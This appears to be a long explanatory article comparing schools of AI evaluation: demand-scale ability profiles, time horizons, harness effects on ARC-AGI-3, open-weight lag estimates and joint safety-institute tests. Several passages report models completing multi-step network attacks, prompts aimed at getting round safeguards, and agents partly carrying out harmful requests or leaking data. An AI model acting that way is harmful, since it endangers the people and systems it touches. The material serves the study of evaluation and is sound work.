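GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, which produced 289,944 ratings. Five people also rated a sample of items and then reached a consensus. The rank correlation between their consensus ratings and GPT-4o's averaged 0.86 across the demands (1 would mean identical rankings).

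To measure one of a model's abilities, the researchers select the items on which no other demand is higher than the demand for that ability. They plot the model's success rate at each level of that demand and fit an S-shaped curve to the points. The model's ability is the level at which it would succeed half the time. Llama-3.1-405B's ability in knowledge of natural sciences is 4.3.

Llama got 62% of the items used for that estimate right. If an evaluator added hundreds of copies of the level-5 items, Llama's average would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3, because its success rate at each level would be the same. Adding new models to the study can't change the estimate either, since it uses only Llama's results.

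The scale still depends on assumptions. The researchers add an artificial point to each curve, with a success rate of zero at level 20, and give that point half the total weight. The point has little effect on the estimate for a model that clearly fails at level 5. But if a model solves more than half of the level-5 items, its ability lies beyond the range of the data, and the estimate depends heavily on the artificial point.

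The resulting profiles show differences that an average score would hide. Larger models have more knowledge, while models that reason step by step before answering are better at logic, mathematics and picking out relevant information. The step-by-step models also did better at understanding other minds, although only about 300 items tested that ability.

The same ratings help explain why benchmarks with similar names give different results. Zhou and colleagues found that a civil service exam meant to test logical reasoning also depends considerably on most of the other abilities. Three benchmarks on reasoning about time covered too narrow a range of difficulty to measure it well. *ADeLe*, a summary by Microsoft, one of the organisations behind the work, notes that the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" test and below 15% on a more demanding one. Two researchers who test a model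 at different levels of difficulty could therefore disagree about whether it can reason.

### Predicting success on new tasks

In principle, an evaluator can predict whether a model will succeed at a task by comparing its abilities with the task's demands. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model with four abilities at levels 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because its second ability is too low. The surplus in its third ability doesn't make up for this, although it would in an arithmetic mean of benchmark scores.

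They get better predictions from a separate program called an assessor. It learns from one model's past results which combinations of demands that model can handle. For a new item, it estimates the model's chance of success from the 18 ratings and the guessing figure, without using the text of the question.

The researchers measure the assessor's accuracy with AUROC, the chance that it rated success as more likely on a randomly chosen item the model got right than on a randomly chosen item the model got wrong. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table gives averages across 15 models, with more weight for the stronger ones, and compares the assessor with two others that work from the text of the question.

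| Items to predict | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned Llama model | Averaged word representations |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Items from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Items from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

On familiar tasks, the assessor trained on demand ratings predicts no better than the fine-tuned Llama model. Its advantage grows as the tasks become less familiar, which is when a user most needs a prediction. Once the items have ratings, training the assessor for one model takes four seconds on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the Llama version.

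An AUROC of 0.75 still means that the assessor gets about one such pair in four wrong. Models that reason before answering were harder to predict on new benchmarks. For OpenAI's o1, the AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71. This is a concern because leading models now generally reason first. Zhou and colleagues think the battery has too few very hard items to show where strong models fail, which is plausible but needs testing.

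Microsoft says the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models like GPT-4o. The preprint reports an AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks and 0.85 on new ones. The 88% therefore looks like an AUROC, not the share of predictions that were right.

Good predictions also don't prove that the list of abilities is correct. Zhou and colleagues report that six of the 18 demands predict about as well as all of them. The ADeLe Team say that the choice of abilities matters little as long as evaluators then test how well it predicts. This suits people who want useful forecasts, but it weakens the case that these 18 abilities are the real components of a model's performance.

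The company with the billing software could use such an assessor to decide which bug reports to send straight to an engineer. It would first have to rate its own reports and record how its assistant performs on them, because the battery contains few tasks in which a model takes many steps and reacts to what happens.

### Human abilities as a template for models

Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (March 2026) also starts from a fixed list. It divides cognition into ten abilities, including perception, memory and social cognition, and proposes to compare models on each with a broad sample of people. The ADeLe Team call it better grounded than a similar earlier proposal, but object that it has no general scales for rating tasks and so can't predict results well. Its comparison with people would be easy for the public to understand. But if a model outscores 80% of adults on a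 memory test, it's unclear whether that score means the same as it would for a person.

That doubt is the main objection to these methods. Human tests work partly because human skills tend to go together. Someone who passes a law exam can usually read an unfamiliar contract and notice when a question is beyond them. A model may have memorised enough to pass the exam without being able to do either. Ye and colleagues call this the problem of construct equivalence, meaning whether the ability or trait being measured is the same thing in models as in people. They also point out that a model's answers vary with the wording of the prompt and the settings, while psychometric methods assume that traits are fairly stable.

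Some evidence supports the objection. Ilić and Gignac began by sorting benchmark results into categories from a leading theory of human intelligence, but couldn't get an acceptable fit. Kearns argues that researchers can't apply whole systems of human abilities to models, and should instead infer abilities from models' own results.

Zhou and colleagues instead define constructs by what tasks demand. A level of 4 in logical reasoning means that a person or model succeeds half the time on tasks that demand that level. The researchers left out human constructs that reveal little about machines, such as processing speed. Their method doesn't assume that abilities are correlated in models as they are in people. It also makes predictions that evaluators can test to find out whether a construct is useful.

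This answers the worry about human tests well, but it only partly answers the worry about human constructs. People wrote the rubrics, and GPT-4o learned from human text, so the levels mostly reflect what people find demanding. A model can fail a task that looks easy on every scale for a reason with no human equivalent. For example, it can miscount the letters in a word because it receives text in fragments and doesn't see single letters. In the supplement to the *Nature* version of *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that all such lists of abilities are "culture-laden", partly because people have to be able to understand them. However, if an assessor keeps failing on one kind of task, evaluators can add a scale for whatever it missed.

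### The cost in items, models and expertise

IRT needs a large and varied group of models. Test designers often want responses from several hundred people before estimating two parameters per item, and there are far fewer independently developed language models than that. Near-copies add little information, and the 4,395 models in Kearns's study have only 64 architectures. With 22 models and one attempt each, the success rate for an item that half of them solve has a margin of error of about 21 percentage points. Mixed-effects models work better with such small samples because they use results from all the items to stabilize the estimate for each one.

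Demand scales work with a single model, which suits an evaluator who has to assess a new release quickly. Their main drawback is that specialists have to write the rubrics and people have to check the automatic ratings. Running more than 16,000 items is also expensive, but evaluators can often use fewer. Zhou and colleagues got nearly the same profiles from a small selection that leaves out items with redundant demands. *Scales++* (2025) uses ratings on 16 of the scales to choose smaller subsets of other benchmarks.

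The battery has very few good items at level 5 or above, and the ADeLe Team acknowledge that much more powerful models have appeared since they finished the first version in March 2025. Zhou and colleagues propose a second rubric that would divide the items now at the top level into levels 5 to 10 and above. Someone would still have to write enough questions at those levels and find people who can check the answers.

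Once a benchmark's items have ratings, anyone can build a model's profile from existing results. But they need to know which items the model got right, and many developers publish only the average score.

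## The same results read in four ways

If a developer publishes item-by-item results, all four schools can work from the same table, but they will draw different conclusions. In an invented example, an evaluator gives two models the same 100 programming tasks, with one attempt at each.

| Tasks | Model A solves | Model B solves |
|---|---|---|
| 40 easy | 40 | 34 |
| 40 medium | 28 | 22 |
| 20 hard | 0 | 6 |
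| All 100 | 68 | 62 |

Someone who runs a benchmark suite would rank A first, by 68 to 62. If the two models' results are independent, chance typically moves that gap by about five points, so a lead of six is weak evidence. The lead also depends on the mix of tasks. With 20 easy tasks and 40 hard ones, B would lead by 51 to 48 if each model kept its own success rates on easy and hard tasks.

A test engineer would start from a requirement. Suppose a company's bug reports resemble the easy tasks, and it wants to be 95% confident that a model resolves at least 90% of them. Model A meets the requirement because its 40 successes in 40 trials support a claim of at least about 93% at that confidence level. B's 34 successes support a claim of only about 73%, so it fails. The hard-task results don't affect this assessment as long as the company never gives the model such tasks.

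If the hard tasks involve breaking into computers, a dangerous-capability evaluator would worry about B, which succeeded on 30% of them. If attempts are independent and the hard tasks are all alike, an attacker who tries five times has an 83% chance of at least one success. But if B always solves the same six tasks and never the other 14, retrying doesn't help. The evaluator couldn't conclude that A is safe either, because its 20 failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%, which would give an attacker a 53% chance of at least one success in five independent tries.

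A psychometrician would plot success against difficulty. A's curve starts higher and falls to zero, while B's falls more slowly, so the two cross somewhere between medium and hard. The simplest form of item response theory, with one ability per model and one difficulty per task, can't reproduce the crossing, because it gives the model with more ability a better chance on every task. When both models have attempted the same tasks, it ranks them by their totals, so it would put A ahead and wrongly predict that A does better on hard tasks too. The crossing is probably real, since two equally good models would split the hard tasks this unevenly only about 2% of the time. The psychometrician could describe it with a separate slope for each model or with a second ability that only the hard tasks require, but 20 hard tasks are too few to show which is right.

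### Opposite extremes

Test engineers and dangerous-capability evaluators both distrust averages. Engineers want to know how badly a model might do at work it is supposed to handle, so a single failure can decide the result. Dangerous-capability evaluators want to know how well it might do at work it should never be given, so a single success can decide the result.

The gap between the chance of succeeding every time and the chance of succeeding at least once grows with repeated attempts. A model that succeeds 30% of the time has about a 0.2% chance of succeeding five times in a row, but an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. A company that needs every fix to work can't use such a model, but a burglar who can try again would find it very useful.

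Caution also leads them to different estimates. B's six successes in 20 are compatible with a true rate from about 14% to 51%, if each limit has 95% confidence. A cautious engineer would plan on 14%, and a cautious dangerous-capability evaluator on 51%. Anyone who asks for a "conservative estimate" of a model's ability therefore has to say whether they want to avoid overestimating it or underestimating it.

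### Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon

METR's original results for Claude Opus 4.5 show the same effect in a real model. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that its 50% time horizon was 4 hours and 49 minutes, the longest anyone had recorded, while its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. So whether Opus 4.5 was a clear advance depends on how often a model has to succeed.

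These two figures are enough to work out the slope of METR's success curve, β, and with it the horizon for any other success rate. The curve can be rewritten as:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × ln(h / t)

Here h is the 50% horizon of 289 minutes. At 80% success, the left side is ln 4, or 1.386, and t is 27 minutes, so ln(h / t) is 2.371. Dividing 1.386 by 2.371 gives a β of about 0.585. With that β, at 99% success the left side is ln 99, or 4.595, so h is about 2,600 times t, and t is about 7 seconds.

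| Success rate | Task length, in human time |
|---|---|
| 99% | 7 seconds |
| 90% | 7 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes (measured) |
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes (measured) |
| 20% | 52 hours |
| 1% | more than 12,000 hours |

The 7-second figure is extrapolated far beyond the data. METR's suite contains tasks that take people only seconds, but the calculation uses only two points on the curve, at 50% and 80%, and assumes that the curve keeps the same shape up to 99%. The same assumption gives Opus 4.5 a 1% chance at a task that would take a person six years of full-time work, although the longest task in the suite took 30 hours. A buyer can conclude that the tasks a company can safely hand over are far shorter than 4 hours and 49 minutes, but not that Opus 4.5 is unreliable on any task that takes a person more than 7 seconds.

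A flat curve like this one is worse for a buyer and better for an attacker than a steeper one. A model with the same 50% horizon but a β of 1 would have a 99% horizon of about three minutes, compared with 7 seconds for Opus 4.5, so a company could rely on it for longer tasks. But its 20% horizon would be only 19 hours, compared with 52 for Opus 4.5, so an attacker who can tolerate many failures would choose Opus 4.5.

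METR has since enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. This makes estimates of recent models' 50% horizons considerably more precise. The larger suite helps buyers less, because confirming a 99% success rate at even one task length takes hundreds of trials.

### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's top scores on the same set of mostly hidden games were 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

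The Standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter lets a model use the memory features its developer built. Astra's features carry its hidden reasoning over from one request to the next and compress long conversations. The best run with the adapter also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

For ranking models, 62.7% is the right figure, because other developers' models were tested under the same conditions. Many people used 99.9% instead. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how Astra's 99.9% spread alongside a score of 7.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which came from the Standard harness. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made this comparison without mentioning the harnesses. With the Standard harness for both models, the gap is still very large,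 at 62.7% to 7.8%. Part of the difference between Astra's two scores comes from the settings. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had shown the same effect for GPT-5.6 Sol in July.

A company that plans to use Astra with OpenAI's memory features should care more about the 99.9%, though it would still have to test the system on its own work. A dangerous-capability evaluator would also use the higher score, and then look for a harness that improves the model's performance further. ARC Prize tried one in which Astra could write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote programs for navigation, combat and predicting patrols.

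Weaker models may gain even more from a good harness. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, claims a score of 99.95% for Claude Opus 5, whose official score is 30.16%. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and a harness can be tuned to particular games. If the harness achieves similar scores on hidden games, the large differences between models in the Standard harness would almost disappear in better harnesses.

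To a psychometrician, the two scores suggest that the harnesses measure different constructs. Astra's score ranges from 17.5% to 62.7% in the Standard harness depending on how much it reasons, but only from 96.7% to 99.9% with the adapter. Even with reasoning switched off, Astra does far better with the adapter than at maximum effort without it. Most of its failures in the Standard harness therefore seem to come from what it kept in its notes, not from an inability to work out the games. In the Standard harness, Astra also scores higher with no reasoning (35.2%) than with a little (17.5%), which wouldn't happen if the score were a clean measure of reasoning ability.

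The two scores don't contradict each other, but they reflect a disagreement about whether deciding what to remember is part of the ability being tested. ARC Prize thinks it is, and expects a future AGI to solve the games with the Standard harness. It now publishes both kinds of score, clearly labelled, so readers who disagree can use the one they need.

### How far open-weight models trail

Governments want to know how soon anyone will be able to download a model that can do what only closed models can do today. The usual method is to find the earliest closed model that matches an open-weight model's score and count the months between their releases. Published estimates range from two to nine months.

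Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its general index for the first part of 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives four to seven months for cyber skills alone. CAISI, its US counterpart, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind across five fields. Even for a single model, the estimate depends on the test. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) matches that Chinese model to closed models released four and six months before it, while the blogger yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) puts it 3.4 months behind on version 4.1 of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index.

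| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model it matches | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Benchmarks DeepSeek chose | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, short cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, simulated network | Below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, five fields | GPT-5 | 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai's own claim, coding | Between Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 2 or less |
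| GLM-5.2 | Intelligence Index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated network | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 |

AISI and CAISI used largely different cyber tests, but both matched GLM-5.2 to Opus 4.6. The longer lag in AISI's simulated network comes from a different kind of task, which requires a model to keep to a plan over many steps. AISI can't tell whether the open models stalled there because they lacked hacking skill or because they lacked persistence. It considers this comparison weaker evidence because it has fewer simulations than short tasks. It also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so the gap might be slightly smaller for an attacker who did.

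#### Averages and best attempts

Even a single test can give two different lags. In July, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly ran Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, ten times on the 32-step network attack that Mythos Preview was the first to complete. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, close to the 16 that AISI had reported for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released five months earlier. But in one attempt Kimi K3 took over the whole network, about three months after Mythos Preview first did so.

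Someone comparing typical performance would say five months, and someone defending a network would say three. But the shorter figure is based on a single success. A model that succeeds a tenth of the time has a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row, so Opus 4.6 may have been just as capable without showing it. Kimi K3 also did much worse on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known browser flaws into working attacks. In 41 tasks, it never achieved the most serious result, running code of its choice, while the strongest models did so in an average of 20.

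#### Months and points

Epoch AI also expressed its four-month lag as a gap of 8 points on its index. But it finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points take about seven months. The gap is also similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

All of these figures can be right, because the best score rises in steps. Suppose the best closed model scores 150 until January, when a new one scores 158. An open model that scores 151 in May is four months behind, because no closed model had reached 151 before January. It is also seven points below the best closed model. yaroslavvb makes the same distinction for GLM-5.2, which matched GPT-5.4's score of 51 3.4 months later, when Claude Fable 5 already had 60.

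The number of months is useful to people preparing for a capability to spread, but a buyer choosing a model today needs to know how much less capable it is than the best one. On CAISI's scale, GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro, so it would solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

#### Dates and forecasts

The lag changes over time. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives Epoch AI's estimate for GLM-5.3 in October 2026. This doesn't contradict the four-month lag that AISI and CAISI found for GLM-5.2 in the summer. Closed models had made a large jump in April, and AISI had warned that it couldn't tell from its result whether open models would make the same jump.

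The gap also depends on which open model is measured. On 3 December 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon Ergo 177 days behind. The nine-month figure in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* is a forecast of what could happen if Chinese developers lose access to chips and can no longer train on the outputs of American models, so it doesn't belong in a comparison of measurements.

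#### Where the estimates really disagree

DeepSeek's two months and CAISI's eight are harder to reconcile, since both are meant to describe the model's general capability. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results and included two that weren't public. V4 Pro scored 44% to Opus 4.6's 60% on CAISI's private software test, and 46% to 63% on private abstract puzzles. But V4 Pro scored slightly higher on all three public mathematics tests. CAISI's total, like the average in the invented example, doesn't show that each model did better on some tests.

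DeepSeek may have reported the benchmarks that suited its model, or the model may have seen some of the public questions in training. CAISI's results can't separate these explanations, because its private tests also cover different subjects from the mathematics tests. New mathematics questions of the same kind and difficulty would help separate them. CAISI also belongs to a government that competes with China in AI, which is a reason to look for confirmation elsewhere. AISI's results for V4 Pro are closer to CAISI's estimate than to DeepSeek's, but they come from an allied government and cover only cyber skills.

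There is also a smaller discrepancy, unrelated to the schools, between two scores for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench. CAISI reported 21.4%, with a standard error of 0.9 points, in a document dated 8 July. The UK AISI and CAISI assessment, published about two weeks later, gives 24%. Chance could account for some of the difference and an unreported change in the set-up for the rest.

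## Literature surveys and joint tests: how separate the schools are

The two scores for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench differed by 2.6 points, even though both came from evaluators of the same school using the same test. Some disagreement between assessments therefore does not come from differences between schools. Literature surveys give an idea of how far apart the schools' methods are. Joint tests, in which government institutes try to test the same model in the same way, show how much results can vary among evaluators who share a method.

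### A map of 126 papers

Burden and colleagues based their classification on more than 125 papers, most of them recent, and labelled each one on eleven points. Three concern goals, including whether the evaluators report an average, an extreme or a curve. Five concern methods, such as whether the evaluators took their tasks from real use or designed them. The other three concern culture, meaning who the evaluators are, why they test and which discipline they come from.

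They compared each pair of papers using the Jaccard distance, the share of the pair's combined labels that only one paper has. If two papers have 11 labels each and share eight, they have 14 different labels between them, six of which belong to only one paper. The distance is then 6/14, or 43%. Software drew a map with similar papers close together, and the papers formed clusters that correspond to six groups.

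| Group | Papers | Share | How it usually sums up results | Usual purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking | 72 | 57% | Average | Comparison |
| Exploratory | 18 | 14% | Average, or reading outputs by hand | Understanding |
| Construct-oriented (psychometric) | 15 | 12% | Curve | Understanding |
| Evals (including dangerous capabilities) | 13 | 10% | Extreme or average | Assurance, understanding |
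| TEVV | 10 | 8% | Extreme | Assurance |
| Real-world impact | 4 | 3% | Average | Comparison |

The counts add up to 132, but the percentages imply a total of 126 papers, because some papers are counted in more than one group. There are at most six of these, fewer than one in twenty. In one, Perez and colleagues had language models write a large, varied set of test questions, which produced a standard benchmark that serves the safety aims of the evals group. Another, CogBench, uses psychological experiments to measure constructs and to test hypotheses, for example that training on human feedback makes models more human-like.

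Two of the six groups fall outside the four schools. Exploratory researchers start from a hypothesis about how models behave and design tasks that rule out other explanations, as psychologists do with people and animals. Berglund and colleagues, for example, showed that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" fail to learn that B is A. That finding helps explain how models learn, but it can't be used to rank them or score their ability.

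Real-world impact researchers study what happens when people use AI, often in randomised trials like the one with laboratory novices. In a study by Si and colleagues, experts judged research ideas from language models to be more novel but less feasible than those from people.

### What the map can't show

The map supports the claim that these papers fall into distinct groups, with few in between, when researchers label them by goals, methods and culture. It is much weaker evidence of how isolated the groups are from one another.

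Burden and colleagues hand-picked the papers for variety, so the counts don't measure how common each school is, and the sample may contain too few papers from the middle ground. They also used the same labels to describe the groups and to draw the map, so the match between groups and clusters is partly a result of the method. Some labels are also debatable, and Burden and colleagues acknowledge that it can be hard to tell an average broken down by category from a rough curve.

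The groups also study different things. Most of the TEVV papers concern systems that act in an environment, such as self-driving cars, while the evals and exploratory papers are almost all about language models. An engineer who tests cars may know of a method for testing chatbots but have no reason to use it.

Burden and colleagues go further and say that the groups overlook one another's contributions. Showing this would require data on who cites whom or who writes papers with whom. If benchmark papers made up 57% of the literature, for instance, TEVV researchers who cited papers without regard to school would direct about 57% of their citations to benchmark papers. A figure of 10% would be a clear sign of isolation. Burden and colleagues didn't count citations or examine how the separation affects standards.

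The surveys report that developers of leading models commonly use benchmarks for skills such as coding and evals for safety, but that other combinations are rare. Some evaluators have since used methods from other schools. METR and Epoch AI both fit psychometric curves to their results, although neither belongs to the psychometric school.

### Which abilities researchers study

A much larger survey sorts papers by subject. In *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*, Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026) drew up a list of 14 broad abilities from research on human cognition. They screened 31,505 papers from four leading AI conferences between 2023 and 2025, and kept the 15,934 about language models. Three language models labelled every paper, and a fourth decided the 8,583 cases where they didn't agree well enough.

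| Ability | Share of papers that study it directly | Number of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding and producing meaning in language | 22.3% | 3,551 |
| Reasoning | 21.3% | 3,388 |
| Making plans and decisions | 13.5% | 2,149 |
| Perception | 12.3% | 1,954 |
| Social reasoning and interaction | 1.8% | 281 |
| Emotion | 1.0% | 162 |
| Understanding other minds | 0.7% | 114 |
| Moral reasoning | 0.6% | 100 |
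| Cultural competence | 0.6% | 95 |
| Creativity and innovation | 0.5% | 75 |

The four abilities missing from the table each have between 3% and 6%. Researchers also often focus on one aspect of an ability. All 100 papers on moral reasoning deal with moral judgement, but only 11 deal with acting on it. A model that can judge what is right may still not do it, so the literature provides far more evidence about this capability than about the matching propensity.

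Some abilities are nearly always studied together with others. For example, 62 papers study both social reasoning and the understanding of other minds, but we would expect only about two if the subjects were unrelated. Comparing the actual and expected numbers of citations between schools in the same way would measure how separate the schools are.

The concentration on reasoning is probably real, because a survey with a different method found something similar. Reasoning made up 18.5% of what the 445 benchmarks reviewed by Bean and colleagues were meant to measure. The exact figures are less certain, because two experts checked only 50 papers. Their agreement was 0.70, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but this seems to measure their agreement with each other, not with the language models.

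The list of abilities reflects the psychometric school's thinking. It has no entry for hacking or growing viruses, so papers on those subjects, if they count at all, fall under headings such as planning and reasoning. The gaps in the research should still concern dangerous-capability evaluators. Few of these papers study the understanding of emotions and other minds, on which manipulation, one of the nine skills that Shevlane and colleagues list, presumably depends.

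### November 2024: one model, three institutes

In the autumn of 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weights model from Meta, as a pilot for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, as it was then called. The Network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes how the institutes used three public benchmarks. They knew at least two were probably saturated, but this didn't matter much because they wanted to compare ways of testing.

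On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The US and Singapore used the same eight. Yet the US measured 96.4%, the UK 94.8% and Singapore 89.9%.

The institutes then exchanged code, read the transcripts together, and found that their software used different methods to pick out the model's final answers and different limits on the length of its reasoning. Once they had aligned these settings, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, so more than 60% of the apparent mistakes had come from the set-up. The UK's score stayed 1.6 points below the American one, which could be due to chance or different worked examples.

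The institutes deliberately wrote different prompts for SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions can't be answered from the text. The score, F1, is higher for answers that contain the right words and few others.

| Institute | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 0 | No | Basic | 73.3 |
| Singapore | 4 | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| US | 0 | Yes | Detailed | 82.7 |

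The US institute spent extra time improving its prompt and so came closer to the model's best performance, while the UK institute's score is nearer to what a user would get by simply asking. Neither institute made a mistake. Dangerous-capability evaluators and benchmark researchers often disagree about how much elicitation is appropriate, but here that choice produced a 9.4-point gap between institutes running the same public benchmark.

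The US alone ran the third test, MMMLU, in 14 languages. Llama did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili. But the worked examples in the prompt were all in English, which may explain part of the gap. The participants suggested that future testers write examples in each language, and discussed registering their methods before a test.

### February 2025: ten languages

Singapore, Japan and the UK led the next exercise, with Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea and the EU. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) covers the main part, which examined whether models' safeguards work in ten languages. This tests propensity more than capability. Singapore gave Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B up to 699 prompts per language on subjects such as violent crime, privacy and attempts to get round the safeguards. People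 who knew each language judged the answers, and so did another language model.

People judged one model's answers acceptable 85.1% of the time on average and the other's 73.7%. The automated judge's verdicts differed from the human ones on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones, and on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages. It often accepted answers that began with a warning but then gave harmful help.

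In Japanese, the disagreement rate was larger than the 11.4-point gap between the two models' averages. An evaluator who relied on the automated judge could therefore get the gap badly wrong, unless the judge's errors affected both models about equally.

Human reviewers weren't a perfect reference either. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, reviewers found room for interpretation even within a single language, and some changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again.

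The Canadian institute, which handled Cantonese, translated the prompts for readers in Hong Kong but judged the answers as they would apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt tested whether a model would help violate the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. That copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so helping was legal there. Two institutes could apply the same rule to the same answer and reach opposite verdicts because their countries' laws differ.

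Singapore repeated the test three times in English and twice in Japanese, and considered the results consistent enough to use a single run. Deciding what counts as acceptable seems to have caused more trouble in this exercise than randomness in the models did.

### July 2025: agents

The Network's third exercise, on agents, had the same participants. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its two parts. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the part on cybersecurity.

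#### Fraud and leaks

Two models each attempted 156 tasks per language in nine languages, using simulated tools. On average, one passed 46% and the other 23%. Two other models served as judges. Depending on the language, one disagreed with the human reviewers in 15% to 36% of cases and the other in 23% to 41%. These disagreement rates are higher than in the previous exercise, though the models and tasks had changed.

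Agents are harder to judge because their steps matter as well as the result. Some agents began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question. Human graders counted this as a failure because the agent had already partly complied, while automated grading sometimes counted it as a pass because the agent hadn't finished.

A pass also meant different things in different tasks. When a request was harmful, the agent passed by refusing, but on a harmless request it could fail because it couldn't use the tools. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks went wrong in execution. The overall pass rate therefore mixes caution with competence, and a clumsy agent might score badly even if it never did anything dangerous.

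The original labels show how often an agent carried out a harmful request completely, which requires both ignoring safety concerns and being able to do the harm. The French institute tried different instructions that had the judge also record whether the tools had failed, so that evaluators could work out how often an agent uses its tools successfully. A dangerous-capability evaluator would want these figures, while a company choosing an assistant would also care about failures on harmless requests. Seah and colleagues recommend reporting pass rates for each type of task, which would serve both.

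South Korea varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, and found no significant effect on safety. Larger models were generally safer, with one exception that may be due to errors by the automated judge.

#### Cybersecurity

The UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two open models on hacking puzzles, 40 from a benchmark called Cybench and 79 from Intercode. They started from a common set-up with ten attempts per task, and each institute then changed one setting at a time. The US didn't take part, but the others used its institute's version of Cybench.

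They separated the effects with HiBayES, a statistical method from the UK institute that is closely related to the mixed models in NIST's AI 800-3. The choice of benchmark had the largest effect. Higher temperatures made one model worse, while changing the prompt or removing one of the tools had no significant effect.

Doubling the budget from 2.5 to 5 million tokens hardly helped either, even though one model had used up its budget in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts. That model seems to have used the tokens on approaches that weren't working. Stronger models may benefit more from larger budgets, since Mythos Preview was still making progress after 100 million tokens in AISI's network simulation.

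These results contrast with those of the pilot, in which small differences had large effects. The pilot's differences came from separate code and from one institute's extra work on its prompt, whereas the cybersecurity testers shared a set-up and made limited changes to it. Sharing code probably removes much of the accidental variation. The models' scores on Cybench were also so low that no setting could have lowered them much.

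### Who ran the models

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Network had published no further joint exercise by October 2026. Smaller groups have continued to run joint tests. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes one by Singapore and South Korea, which used 12 routine tasks, such as employee onboarding, to study how agents leak data when nobody is attacking them. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together.

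Adan and colleagues checked the published reports for what each of the ten member institutes had done. Three ran models in the pilot, four in the second exercise and six in the third. The reports don't record Canada or Kenya running a model in any of the three exercises. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the agent exercise, but Singapore ran them, and the scoring followed Singapore's guides. The reports may leave out some of the participants' work, and they don't show whether institutes chose these roles.

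This division of labour can hide disagreement, because institutes that score the same outputs with the same guide cannot find out whether they would have prompted the model differently or set other limits. The variation in the last two exercises is therefore probably smaller than if all the institutes had worked independently. The institutes worked most independently in the pilot, but only three took part and the tests were easy.

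### Disagreement inside one school

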